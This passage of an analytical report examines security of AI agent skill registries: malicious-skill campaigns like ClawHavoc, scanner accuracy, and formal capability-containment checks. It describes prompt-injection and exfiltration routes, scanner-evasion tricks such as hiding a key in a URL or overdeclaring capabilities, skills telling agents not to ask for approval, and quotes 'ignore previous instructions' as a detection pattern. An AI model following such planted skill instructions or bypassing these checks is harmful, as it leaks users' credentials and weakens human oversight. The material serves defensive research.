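The other two hosts have similar but smaller gaps. OpenClaw runs its tools for reading and editing files in the sandbox once the user turns the sandbox on. Codex's sandbox covers its built-in file operations, but OpenAI lists app connectors, MCP servers and browser use among the features with separate controls. Codex always prompts the user before it uses a connected tool labeled as destructive, but this check depends on the tool's own label, so a tool that deletes records without that label might not trigger the prompt.

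Web searches can also bring hostile text to the model, even when the script has no network access. By default, Codex searches OpenAI's index of pages instead of fetching them live, which OpenAI says reduces exposure to planted instructions. A search might therefore not immediately return the new version of a page swapped after review, as in AIR's experiment. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

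A user can close the gap in Claude Code by running the entire host inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which applies the operating-system limits to the whole process. Anthropic considers the command sandbox alone insufficient for fully unattended work. The runtime was still a research preview in November 2026, and it takes more configuration because the host must be allowed to contact Anthropic and save its own files. Everything inside the runtime, including collect.py, gets the same permissions. A user who wants tighter limits for the script can run the command sandbox inside a container or virtual machine, which restricts the agent's tools while the sandbox further restricts its commands.

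When the agent runs in OpenAI's or Anthropic's cloud, bundled scripts run there rather than on the user's computer. Anthropic's cloud sessions run in a virtual machine with a default list of allowed hosts. A separate proxy keeps the user's main GitHub token outside the virtual machine, and the agent receives credentials with a narrower scope. Altered instructions could still lead the model to damage the project it is working on, because it needs permission to change that project.

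## January to March 2026: registries begin to scan skills

A sandbox limits what a harmful skill can do after installation. A registry can act earlier by refusing to list the skill, but few registries tried to do this at the start of 2026. In January, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills for *Do Not Mention This to the User* from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, neither of which vetted the skills it listed.

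### ClawHavoc and the first registry scans

The security firm Koi discovered a campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February, according to Antiy's *ClawHavoc*. Koi checked all 2,857 skills in the registry and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from that campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026) describes skills that posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and software updaters. Another 29 had names resembling ClawHub's. The skills' documentation told users to install a "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, the prerequisite was Atomic Stealer, a commercial program that steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700.

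The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that same month that OpenClaw, which runs ClawHub, had responded by checking every published skill with VirusTotal. VirusTotal combines about seventy antivirus engines with a language model. ClawHub approves a skill automatically if the model judges it benign, attaches a warning if it looks suspicious, and blocks the download if it looks malicious. It also rescans every active skill daily. OpenClaw told users that the scanning was "not a silver bullet".

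ClawHub has since added more scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of May, a language model was using the results of three of them and information about a skill's origin to reach a verdict.

By March, Vercel's site skills.sh was using outside scanners from Gen Digital, Socket and Snyk, according to *MalSkills* (2026). Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* also has a section for audits. The scanners run as remote services, so outside researchers can see their verdicts but not how they reach them. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two catalogues Liu and colleagues studied still had no scanner in November.

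### Scanning the release-notes skill

The quickest check is for known malware. ClawHub packs a skill's folder into a ZIP file the same way every time, so identical folders have identical hashes. It then looks up the hash at VirusTotal. A new skill like release-notes has no match, so ClawHub uploads the whole folder for analysis. The antivirus engines would probably recognise a copy of Atomic Stealer in the scripts folder. They are much less likely to recognise a harmful version of collect.py that nobody has reported, or a sentence in SKILL.md that asks for the user's passwords.

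Pattern rules search for suspicious wording and code. One rule might look for "ignore previous instructions" in SKILL.md, and another for commands that open login keys. These rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but they also match harmless text. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged `re.compile()`, an ordinary Python function that prepares a text search, as code injection.

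A scanner can also trace data through a script, a method called taint tracking. It marks data from a sensitive source, such as a saved credential, and follows it from one variable to the next. If the data reaches a point where it can leave the computer, such as a web request, the scanner raises an alarm. Suppose the team's issue tracker is private. The honest collect.py then reads an access token and sends it to the tracker to log in, while a harmful version sends the same token to an attacker. Both versions move a credential to the network, and only the address differs. (Formal checks, which researchers began to publish in March 2026, try to prove what such code can and cannot do.)

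A language model can take the address into account by comparing the code with the skill's stated purpose. It might pass the script because the tracker is a sensible source for release notes. But the description of release-notes mentions only a project's history, so a strict model could flag the script for also contacting a website. The author could fix this by mentioning the tracker in the description.

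In a trial run, the scanner starts the skill in an isolated environment and records what it does. Liu and colleagues ran skills in containers with fake credentials and monitored their network traffic and file access. They ran each skill several times with different inputs, for up to 60 seconds. A trial of release-notes would need a sample project with some Git history and a fake tracker token. If the skill sent the token to an address other than the tracker's, reviewers would have strong evidence of theft. Koc and colleagues consider such trials the most accurate way to assess risk, but expensive to run on a whole registry.

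### SkillSpector

NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, a free, open-source scanner, combines all of these methods except trial runs. In May 2026 it looked for 64 patterns in 16 categories, including hidden instructions, credential theft and undeclared capabilities. Its first stage applies pattern rules, traces data, searches for malware signatures and checks the skill's software packages for known flaws. In an optional second stage, a language model examines the skill.

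SkillSpector adds 50 points to a skill's risk score for each critical finding, 25 for each high-severity one, 10 for each medium and 5 for each low. It multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill contains executable scripts, and it advises against installing any skill that scores above 50. Even the honest version of release-notes could fail the first stage under these rules.

| What SkillSpector could find in release-notes | Severity | Points |
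| - | - | - |
| collect.py starts Git as a separate program | High | 25 |
| collect.py sends a request to the issue tracker | Medium | 10 |
| The skill uses files and the network but has no permissions field | Medium | 10 |

The points add up to 45, and the multiplier raises the score to 58.5. The actual result would depend on how the author wrote collect.py. But the last finding comes from the skill format, because the standard header has no permissions field.

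The second stage should help here. According to Yang and colleagues, three specialised model passes check for problems such as prompt injection and mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour. Another pass then reviews every finding and keeps only those it confirms as malicious with enough confidence. A capable model should classify Git commands as normal for a tool that summarises a project's history.

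NVIDIA says this stage raises precision, the share of findings that are correct, to about 87%. SkillSpector is based on *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which measured 86.7% precision for its own scanner on 200 skills. NVIDIA's figure appears to come from that study, so it is weak evidence of how SkillSpector's current version performs.

A version of the scanner that users ran in September had 71 patterns. NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.8.1* (2026), released on 6 August, changed the scanner so that a malformed answer from the language model affects only its own batch. *SkillSpector v2.9.3* reports the analysis as incomplete if the model still gives no usable answer after several tries. Otherwise, a failed check could look like one that found nothing.

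NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* recommends that publishers hold back any skill with a high or critical finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it. The release-notes author would have to accept the call to Git, because the script can't work without it.

### How many shared skills are malicious

Published estimates range from less than 1% to about a quarter, largely because researchers counted different things.

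| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
| - | - | - | - |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two catalogues, January 2026 | Skills that behaved maliciously in a trial run and that two reviewers judged intentional | 157 (0.16%) |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 42,447 skills from major marketplaces | Skills with at least one potentially dangerous pattern | 26.1% |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills, mostly from ClawHub | Malicious payloads that researchers confirmed by hand | 76 (1.9%) |
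| Koi | All 2,857 skills on ClawHub, around 1 February 2026 | Skills that researchers judged malicious | 341 (11.9%) |

Liu and colleagues had the strictest definition. They first searched the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help check the instructions, and found 4,287 candidates. When they ran these in containers, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented website. Two researchers independently examined all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious. Most of the rest were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers.

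*Agent Skills in the Wild*, by some of the same researchers, counted vulnerabilities as well as attacks, so its 26.1% figure includes skills with scripts carelessly left open to misuse as well as skills written to steal. The study found more serious signs, suggesting malicious intent, in 5.2% of skills, but did not confirm that intent by running them. Its sample size is uncertain, since NVIDIA gives it as 42,447 skills and Koc and colleagues list 31,132.

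The count depends on the definition even within Snyk's one sample. Besides the 76 malicious payloads, Snyk found critical flaws that exposed credentials in 283 skills (7.1%), according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) states that its researchers did not have time to review every skill their scanner flagged, so the 76 are not a full count.

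Koi's estimate also depends on place and date, because Koi examined ClawHub during an attack. Unit 42 cites an even higher early estimate from the security firm Bitdefender, which found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed. By 31 May, after months of scanning and removals, ClawHub's own automated checks classed only 206 of 67,453 skills (0.3%) as malicious.

Counting copies separately also raises the totals. One publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, using a single template to impersonate 85 brands. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, and 86% of them used a fake prerequisite. When Yang and colleagues removed the duplicates from that collection, 193 skills remained. Separate counts help estimate how likely a user is to come across a malicious skill, but they exaggerate the number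 of different attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. For example, most alarms would be false if a registry scanned the 98,380 skills in Liu and colleagues' sample with a hypothetical tool that caught 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. This assumes that the 157 confirmed malicious skills are the only ones in the sample.

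```
True alarms:    0.95 × 157    ≈   149
False alarms:   0.05 × 98,223 ≈ 4,911
Share correct:  149 / (149 + 4,911) ≈ 3%
```

Cisco's pattern-based scanner did worse on the same skills. Liu and colleagues calculate that at most 1.1% of its alarms were correct, even if it caught all 157.

The count of 157 malicious skills is a minimum, because the trial runs could reveal only what a skill did in a short time. Liu and colleagues reviewed a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93% of those contained malicious behaviour that the trials had not triggered. If that share held for all the unconfirmed candidates, the sample would contain about 4,000 malicious skills, and about 45% of the imagined scanner's alarms would be correct. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most of the unconfirmed skills that acted suspiciously in trial runs were benign.

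Yang and colleagues confirmed only 95 of the 157 skills as malicious. They reclassified 34 as benign and judged the other 28 to be either risky but not malicious, or unclear in intent. If the sample contained 95 malicious skills, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

In September, *A skill scanner flagged 15 of our 53 skills to delete* (Churchill, 2026) reported one of two small tests at Workloft, a company that runs a fleet of AI agents. The scanner, SkillSpector, advised against installing 15 skills, almost all of them official vendor plugins.

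In November, *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours* (Alfred and Bob, 2026) described a second test, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. SkillSpector produced 276 high or critical findings, not counting thousands of repeated hits from one rule. The team read all 276 and found nothing malicious. Seven were accurate, including four about older skills that told the agent to read a credentials file. Many of the others came from documentation, test files and skills that quoted a hostile instruction to warn the agent against it.

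The team also wrote and planted ten malicious skills. A rule that blocked any skill with a high or critical finding stopped nine of them, but would also have blocked 41 of the 107 harmless items. Four of the ten would have passed under SkillSpector's own score. Ten skills written by the testers are too few to establish a detection rate, and the team used only the first stage, without a language model.

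### Tests of accuracy

Yang and colleagues ran a much larger test, with six scanners, 886 malicious skills and 591 harmless ones. Other researchers had written most of the malicious skills for testing, but 243 came from public registries. Some scanners performed very differently depending on which language model they used.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills wrongly blocked |
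| - | - | - | - |
| ClawHub's own rules | Pattern rules | 7.4% | 0% |
| SkillSpector | First stage only | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| SkillSpector | Both stages, with Qwen3.6 | 68.7% | 7.0% |
| SkillSpector | Both stages, with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter | An agent using Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% |

The best overall performer was skill-vetter, a set of instructions that guides an agent through a review, but no registry in the study used it. About 96% of its alarms were correct in this test, where 60% of the skills were malicious. At the same error rates, only about 2% of its alarms would be correct on the January sample, which had 157 malicious skills.

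By contrast, ClawHub's own rules never blocked a harmless skill, which makes them suitable for removing skills automatically, but they missed more than 90% of malicious ones.

Yang and colleagues also traced the errors to their causes. More than a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to credentials or local data. One scanner blocked clawcall, a skill that makes phone calls for the user, because the skill sent its access key to the service that had issued the key. Scanners that used language models often noticed a malicious instruction but then rated it as minor or dismissed it during a later review. Better prompts helped with this, and skill-vetter's overall score improved in eight of nine settings after the researchers revised its instructions.

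*When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) offers more evidence that the wording of the question matters. It tested whether scanners could find instructions that weaken human oversight, such as telling an agent not to ask for approval. The best scanner set-up scored 0.36 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The same model scored 0.65 when the researchers asked it specifically about oversight instead of whether the skill was malicious. In most set-ups, 23% to 29% of the scanners' flags were on instructions that strengthened oversight. A scanner could therefore flag release-notes for a line that told the agent to ask before publishing.

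### Agreement between scanners

Scanners rarely agree on which ClawHub skills to flag. Koc and colleagues, who work at OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared VirusTotal, ClawHub's static rules and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, but all three flagged only 468. Agreement between any two scanners, corrected for chance, was at most 0.08, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A registry could reduce false alarms by acting only when several scanners agreed, if their mistakes were independent, but it would then ignore the 82% of flagged skills that only one scanner flagged.

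The scanners look for different things, so low agreement doesn't mean they are all inaccurate. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware in files, while SkillSpector, in ClawHub's set-up, mostly checked for risky instructions and declared capabilities. VirusTotal flagged 73% of the skills that ClawHub finally labelled malicious and SkillSpector flagged only 7%, so a rule that required both scanners to flag a skill would miss most of the malicious ones. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills in the "suspicious" group, which ClawHub marks for review.

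Koc and colleagues measured agreement rather than accuracy because ClawHub's final labels came from a language model. *After the Party* (2026) compared three ClawHub scanners with separate reference judgments on 276 cases. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that deserved a flag, and between 51% and 75% of their flags were correct. About 24% of the cases that no scanner flagged also deserved a flag. Across the registry, the three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all scanned.

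Results on skills.sh also depend on the auditor. *Context Matters* (2026) found that the share of skills that failed ranged from 3.8% with one scanner to 13.8% with another, with little overlap among the skills the scanners flagged. A user who sees one failed audit and two passes still has to work out what the failed audit checked for.

Too many warnings can be as unhelpful as conflicting ones. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills for which they had its reports. Users would have to give up nearly half of those skills to follow that advice, and if they learned to ignore it, they would also miss the warnings that mattered.

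### After a clean result

*MalSkills* reports 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that already claimed to run security checks, among them ClawHub and skills.sh.

Better detection would help, but the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on who wants it and why. A skill that copies meeting notes to another service may be useful to one user but cause a serious leak for another whose meetings are confidential. Koc and colleagues describe a skill that openly saves a user's meeting notes as local files, using the user's existing login. SkillSpector gave it the maximum risk score of 100, while ClawHub rated it clean. Both results are defensible because the skill has sensitive access and its description discloses it. Scanning the skill cannot show whether a particular user's employer permits that access.

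Outside content can also change after the scan, as the linked page did in AIR's experiment. A scanner that follows a link checks only the page the server sends at that moment. ClawHub's daily scans can catch malware that antivirus companies have only recently identified, but a linked page could still change an hour after each scan.

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) found similar weaknesses in skills with no apparent malicious purpose. Its scanner examined 2,197 public skills, and three outside analysts confirmed 41 distinct vulnerabilities. Five of these vulnerabilities let a third party supply instructions that an agent would follow in later sessions. For example, if the release-notes skill downloaded the team's style guide at every run and saved it as a standing instruction, whoever controlled the guide could still direct the agent after the scan.

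Publishers can avoid some of this risk by putting a copy of the outside text in the skill's folder. A scanner can then read the copy, and any change to it also changes the folder's hash. This would work for a style guide, but not for ticket titles, because release-notes needs the latest ones, including those from tickets filed after the scan.

### What scanning removes, and the case for curated catalogues

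Despite these limits, scanning can easily detect campaigns like ClawHavoc and the brand impersonation, which both relied on large numbers of nearly identical skills. Every skill from the brand impersonator contained the same 26 lines, so a registry that searched for those lines could have stopped more than half of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed. Attackers can rewrite their templates, but that takes time, and meanwhile fewer users install the old versions.

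Scanners also find careless mistakes. ClawHub's static rules flagged passwords, keys or similar secrets in the text of 1,219 skills. Some of these are presumably placeholders, but a publisher who has left a real key in a public folder needs to know quickly. The accurate findings in Workloft's second test also concerned habits and settings rather than attacks.

A large registry could afford to run SkillSpector. In Yang and colleagues' test, its first stage took about a second per skill. Adding GPT-5.4 cost about 16 cents per skill, or roughly $14,000 for all 85,130 skills they collected from ClawHub. Using Qwen3.6 instead would cost about $270 in total, but SkillSpector caught fewer malicious skills with it. The time people spend on false alarms costs more than the scans.

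The main argument for curated catalogues, in which maintainers choose which skills to admit, is that scanning them produces few enough false alarms for a person to investigate properly. In a catalogue of 100 harmless skills, a scanner that wrongly flagged 5% would produce about five alarms. The same error rate produced almost 5,000 in the January sample. Curators can also start with publishers they know and check a skill against the rest of its project. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) cites a large survey in which comparing flagged skills with their source repositories cleared most of them.

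*Scientific Agent Skills* describes one such library, for research agents. Its maintainers publish their scan results, explain which alarms they consider false and offer a way to contest a finding. At the time of the report, the scanner had not marked 16 of the skills as safe, and 11 had at least one critical finding. The maintainers had found a common false alarm, which occurs when a skill reads its own access key and contacts its own service. They had also found and fixed a real problem. They still tell users to read a skill before trusting it and not to install the whole library.

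Curation excludes many honest publishers, and every new skill or update adds to the work. Koi argues that manual review cannot keep up once a registry has more than 2,000 skills. Skills from known publishers also need review. Koc and colleagues describe a skill for controlling Roku television devices, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer. It worked as described, but it also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram, with no clear control over who could send them.

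## March to June 2026: checking a skill against what it declares

In March 2026, researchers began to publish checks for whether a skill does anything it hasn't declared. This is a narrower test than scanning for malice, which requires guessing what the publisher intended. A password manager that declares its access to saved passwords passes, but a weather skill that reads them without declaring it fails, whether its publisher meant to steal them or was just careless.

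### The containment test

Let *D* be the set of capabilities that a skill declares, and *A* the set that a checker infers from its code and instructions. (Li and colleagues used *A* for everything the agent can do, but here it covers only what one skill would do.) The skill passes if every capability in *A* is also in *D* (*A* ⊆ *D*). If it fails, *A* \ *D* is the set of inferred capabilities that it didn't declare.

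Suppose the author of release-notes declares three capabilities. The honest collect.py passes, and a version that steals login keys fails:

```
D = {read the project, run Git, contact the tracker}

Honest script
A = {read the project, run Git, contact the tracker}
A \ D = { }                                            pass

Altered script
A = {read the project, run Git, contact the tracker,
     read login keys, contact another website}
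A \ D = {read login keys, contact another website}     fail
```

Comparing the two sets is trivial, but neither is easy to get. The standard header has no field for *D*, so a checker has to rely on an extra field or on the description. The release-notes description leaves out the tracker, so even the honest script could fail the check.

Errors in *A* matter more. A checker may reject a skill whose declaration is accurate if it lists a capability the skill never uses, and may pass a harmful skill if it misses one the skill does use. Computer scientists call an analysis sound if it never misses a capability, even if it lists some that the skill never uses.

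### SkillFortify

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) presents SkillFortify, a Python tool that aims for a sound *A*. In its threat model, an attacker can intercept, replace, add or suppress any skill on its way to the user. The attacker can also publish skills with false declarations and alter a registry's entries, but can't forge a signature without the private key.

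Bhardwaj adapted this attacker from a standard model for studying communication protocols. He proves that no attacker in this kind of model could do more. The proof sorts every possible action into categories that the list of powers already covers, so it adds little to the list. The proof also assumes that nobody can break out of a correctly built sandbox.

SkillFortify divides a skill's access into eight resources: files, the network, environment variables, the shell (which runs commands), other skills, the clipboard, the browser and databases. Each resource gets one of four levels, which in ascending order are none, read, write and admin. The skill passes if, for every resource, the inferred level is no higher than the declared level.

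The tool infers access levels from fixed rules. A web address in the skill means at least read access to the network, and a request method that sends or changes data means write access. Any shell command counts as write access to the shell. If several rules apply to one resource, the tool assigns the highest level. This is a simple form of abstract interpretation, which calculates a summary meant to cover all of a program's possible runs instead of running it. A separate stage searches for dangerous patterns, such as a downloaded script passed directly to the shell.

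Bhardwaj describes how the tool reads code inside SKILL.md but doesn't mention separate script files, so suppose release-notes now keeps its script's code in SKILL.md. Under the published rules, three versions of that code would compare with the declaration as follows.

| Resource | Declared | Honest script | Script that uploads a login key | Script that hides the key in a web address |
| - | - | - | - | - |
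| Files | Read | Read | Read | Read |
| Network | Read | Read | Write | Read |
| Shell | Write | Write | Write | Write |
| Result | | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Both altered scripts steal the key. The one that uploads it fails the containment test because uploading needs write access to the network. The other passes because it puts the key in the address of an ordinary page request, which counts as reading. SkillFortify's levels don't distinguish a project file from a login key, or the tracker from a thief's website. The pattern search might still catch the second script.

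The main theorem states that if the tool reports no violations, no run of the skill will use any resource above its declared level. The argument is short:

```
actual access ≤ inferred level ≤ declared level
```

SkillFortify checks the right-hand inequality for each skill, while the left-hand one depends on the inference rules. Bhardwaj shows that each rule assigns a high enough level to the operations it recognises, but not that the rules recognise every operation. He limits the guarantee to "the operations it extracts". The theorem does not cover a command that a script assembles from fragments while it runs.

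The published rules can also miss network access in ordinary commands. `git push` needs no web address if the project has a saved server, so the rules would record shell access but no network access. A skill that declared only shell access could therefore pass the check and still send the project to that server.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 generated examples, half of them malicious. It detected 250 of the 270 malicious ones (92.6%) and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.96. It missed all eight cases in which a public skill took the name of a private one, and four of the eight cases that used look-alike names. Recognising either kind requires a list of legitimate names.

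These results provide little evidence about the theorem. The pattern search alone caught all 250, and a rule for tracing data flows added nothing, which Bhardwaj reports as a negative result. The patterns and the malicious examples also drew on the same published incidents. Real skills often run programs and contact websites for good reasons, and Bhardwaj says a sample of harmless skills from real installations would be "the sterner test".

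SkillFortify can also choose compatible versions of skills that depend on one another, leaving out any that need capabilities the user hasn't allowed. For 1,000 skills this took a median of 27 milliseconds.

Its trust score is less convincing. By default, the score gives 30% weight to evidence about the publisher, 30% to the analysis, 20% to use and reviews, and 20% to past vulnerabilities. If the analysis finds no problems in a new skill from an anonymous publisher, and the skill has no known vulnerabilities, it would score 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. That would earn it the label "community verified" even though nobody has used it.

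### Metere's three layers

Even a complete analysis of a skill's scripts doesn't cover the model, which can call tools on its own. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) therefore treats scripts and the model separately. A program can analyse the scripts in advance. The model is unpredictable, so Metere assumes that an attacker may control all of its requests, and checks those requests rather than the model.

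| Layer | How it works | What it proves if its assumptions hold |
| - | - | - |
| Script analysis | A tool summarises every effect that the scripts could have | No run of a bundled script goes beyond *D* |
| Tool-call check | A gate between the model and the host's tools rejects any call whose capability is not in *D* | No undeclared call reaches a tool, whatever the model has read |
| Bounded search | A tool examines all possible sessions up to a fixed length | In sessions of that length, nothing changes without an approved entry in the log |

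A skill that passes all three reaches FORMAL, the highest of four levels in Metere's scheme. The host then stops asking the user to approve irreversible actions that the skill has declared.

The script analysis is stricter than SkillFortify's. It records which websites and file paths a script uses, so it can tell the tracker from another website. If a script runs text as code or starts a program that isn't part of the skill, the analysis assumes the script could do anything. In Metere's worked example, a skill declared that it would fetch web pages and read a cache folder, but the analysis found that its script also wrote to the folder. By the same rules, the honest release-notes skill would fail because collect.py starts Git. Its author would have to find another way for the skill to read the project's history or accept a lower level.

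The tool-call check uses refinement types, which let a programmer attach a condition to a kind of value. Here the condition is that a call's capability is in *D*. If the host's code passes the type checker and offers no way around the gate, a planted instruction can't make the model use an undeclared tool.

Metere also calculates a limit on how much information each call can leak. The gate has |*D*| + 1 possible results, one for each declared capability and one for a refusal, so each result conveys at most log₂(|*D*| + 1) bits. The release-notes skill declares three capabilities, so its limit is log₂ 4 = 2 bits per call.

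That limit applies only to the name of the capability, not to the rest of the call. A request to the tracker also contains text, which the gate passes on. A random 20-character password of letters and digits contains about 119 bits, and a single permitted request could carry all of it, so the limit does not prevent data theft.

Metere suggests limiting the bounded search to about 100 calls, after which the host's own check of the log takes over. In his worked example, a solver finishes the search in seconds, but the published code tries every sequence. With three capabilities, a 100-call search would mean trying 4¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 10⁶⁰. Metere describes exhaustive search as practical for up to eight calls. The published script analysis relies on text patterns, so the soundness theorem covers it only if those patterns miss nothing.

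The theorem that combines the layers also has a flaw. It states that every capability in a session's record is in *D*, but Metere's definition of the record includes calls that the gate refused. If a model attempted an undeclared call, it would break the property even though the gate refused the call. The argument does hold for actions that take place, which are what matter to users.

Metere lists three remaining risks. The model can reveal a secret in an ordinary message, which requires no capability. Something outside the system can change between the approval of an action and its execution. An attacker can trick or force a person into approving a harmful request. Metere also excludes side channels, such as the timing of requests, and assumes that the host works correctly. His evidence is the worked example, a demonstration skill and 53 software tests, and he reports no trial on a large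 set of published skills.

### How often real skills match their declarations

*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compares what 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry declare with what they contain. Wu, Li and Liu work at Palo Alto Networks, whose Unit 42 presents the results to a wider audience in *Trust No Skill*.

Behavioral Integrity Verification (BIV) describes *D* and *A* with 29 capabilities, such as reading sensitive files, sending credentials and telling the model to conceal something. BIV derives *D* from the skill's metadata, using a parser for the structured fields and a language model for the descriptions. It derives *A* from the code and instructions. It traces data through Python scripts, searches JavaScript and shell scripts for patterns, and uses a language model to look for capabilities in the prose. The model must quote the skill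 to support each capability, and BIV discards any claim whose quotation it can't find in the text.

BIV reads a skill's prose, so it can catch tricks that need no code. One skill's stated purpose was messaging integration, but its text instructed the agent to use it for every question and never ask the user anything.

BIV found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of skills, or 91.0% by a broader count that includes mismatches it couldn't group with others. Slightly more than half of the 250,706 mismatches were undeclared capabilities, and the rest were declared capabilities that the skill never used.

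Wu and colleagues attribute 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to oversight and 18.9% to malicious intent. They find that 57.9% of all skills need only better documentation (Unit 42 puts this at 72.5%), while 5.0% contain a multi-step attack pattern, such as reading a secret and then sending it. Most mismatches are plausibly innocent, since the format has no place for authors to list capabilities.

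The split depends on how the researchers sorted the mismatches. Their rules treat unused declarations as harmless, and these make up about 40% of the mismatches that BIV could group. If all the malicious labels belong to undeclared capabilities, about 31% of the undeclared capabilities were labeled malicious.

Other rules may exaggerate malice. BIV can label an undeclared credential as theft if the skill also makes an outgoing request. It doesn't record where the request goes, so an ordinary login to a private tracker could count as theft. Another rule labels any undeclared command aimed at controlling the model as hijacking, so the finding that 96% of such commands are malicious is largely a result of the rule itself.

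BIV classed 8.8% of the skills as malicious, compared with 0.3% in ClawHub's own checks at the end of May. ClawHub had removed skills in the meantime, and the definitions of "malicious" differ. Wu and colleagues describe their flagged skills as candidates for review, not confirmed attacks.

They also tested BIV as a malware detector on 906 skills. It caught 92.8% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.949. But the researchers had generated 360 of the 404 malicious skills themselves, using published attack methods. BIV caught 28 of the 44 real ones, and its F1 on that part of the test was 0.68. A language model that read the same 44 skills without BIV's evidence caught 14.

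In one of the real cases, a single line of code in a skill for editing presentations opened a connection that let an attacker control the computer. The language models classified the skill as safe. BIV flagged it only because a fixed rule overrides the model when the code shows serious enough signs of danger.

Most of the mismatches that BIV reports are real. Two people checked 150 of them, and where both reached a definite answer, the evidence supported between 88% and 98% of the claims. Missed capabilities are a bigger problem, since a panel of language models estimated that BIV finds only about 65% to 70% of the capabilities in a skill. Its *A* is therefore not sound, and a match doesn't prove that a skill stays within its declaration.

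### Prose and later downloads

A soundness theorem works for a program because the program's text determines what it can do. A model may interpret the same sentence differently from one session to the next, and Bhardwaj explicitly excludes this from his guarantee. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a test of agents that use risky skills, suggests that agents may treat a skill's procedure as legitimate guidance and use authority that the user didn't mean to grant.

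One line in SKILL.md asks for an appendix containing the password file. SkillFortify would at most record that the skill reads a file, which release-notes already declares. BIV's language model might not detect the line. Metere's gate could block the request if the declaration limited reading to the project folder and the gate checked the path. His worked example records paths, but his formal definition of containment uses only the type of capability.

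Content that a skill fetches later is also missing from *A*. A checker would have inferred network access from the link in AIR's skill and probably found nothing wrong, since the linked page was still harmless at that point.

An advance check can at least treat some downloads as warning signs. BIV flags code that downloads a file and runs it, and Metere's analysis does not certify scripts that run code it can't inspect. The gate has an advantage here because it checks each call when the model makes it, whichever page prompted it. It would stop the agent from running a downloaded script unless the skill had declared that it runs programs.

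### Combining two safe skills

People usually install several skills, and the agent can use all of them in one session. As *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) points out, the agent then has the union of their capabilities. If each skill stays within its own declaration, the pair stays within the two declarations together:

```
If A₁ ⊆ D₁ and A₂ ⊆ D₂, then A₁ ∪ A₂ ⊆ D₁ ∪ D₂
```

This is true but not very reassuring, because the combined declaration can permit an attack that neither skill could carry out alone. Suppose a user adds a second skill that checks the computer's settings files for mistakes. It can read passwords in those files but can't use the network. The release-notes skill can contact the tracker but can't read files outside the project. A malicious ticket title could tell the agent to read a password with one skill and put it in a tracker request with the other, and both actions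 would be within the declarations.

*Runaway Reaction* (2026) proves the general point by considering every arrangement of the skills' capabilities. If all the arrangements available to a pair are safe, each skill must be safe alone, because its own arrangements are among them. But two skills that are safe alone can be unsafe together, because the pair has extra arrangements, such as reading with one skill and sending with the other, which a checker misses if it examines the skills separately.

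Metere nevertheless lists leakage between skills among the attacks that his method eliminates. He argues that the gate holds each skill to its own declaration, and that no skill can lend a capability to another. But the model can pass information between skills even if neither lends the other a capability. The password enters the context window when the model uses the settings skill, and remains there when the model writes a request to the tracker. The gate also has to match each call to a skill, and the correct match may be unclear when the model is following instructions from both.

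Bhardwaj leaves the effects of combining skills to future work. A host could check the whole installed set against a list of dangerous combinations, such as the ten that *When Safe Skills Collide* uses to decide whether a skill is safe on its own. The host would have to repeat the check whenever the user added or updated a skill. The check could also raise many false alarms, since many harmless sets of skills can both read private files and contact websites.

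### Declarations that ask for too much

A publisher can pass the containment test by declaring everything. If *D* includes every file, program and website, then *A* ⊆ *D* holds for any skill, even ransomware. The test can fail an honest author who forgets to declare a capability and pass a thief who declares every capability the skill uses. BIV reports declared capabilities that a skill never uses, but a thief's skill may use all of them.

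Metere considers excessive declarations "loud" because an operator can see them. That helps only if someone reads the declaration and knows what the skill should need. A request for every file and every website would look absurd in release-notes but might seem reasonable in a backup tool. Misjudging a declaration is especially serious in Metere's scheme, because a skill at the FORMAL level can take the irreversible actions it has declared without asking the user.

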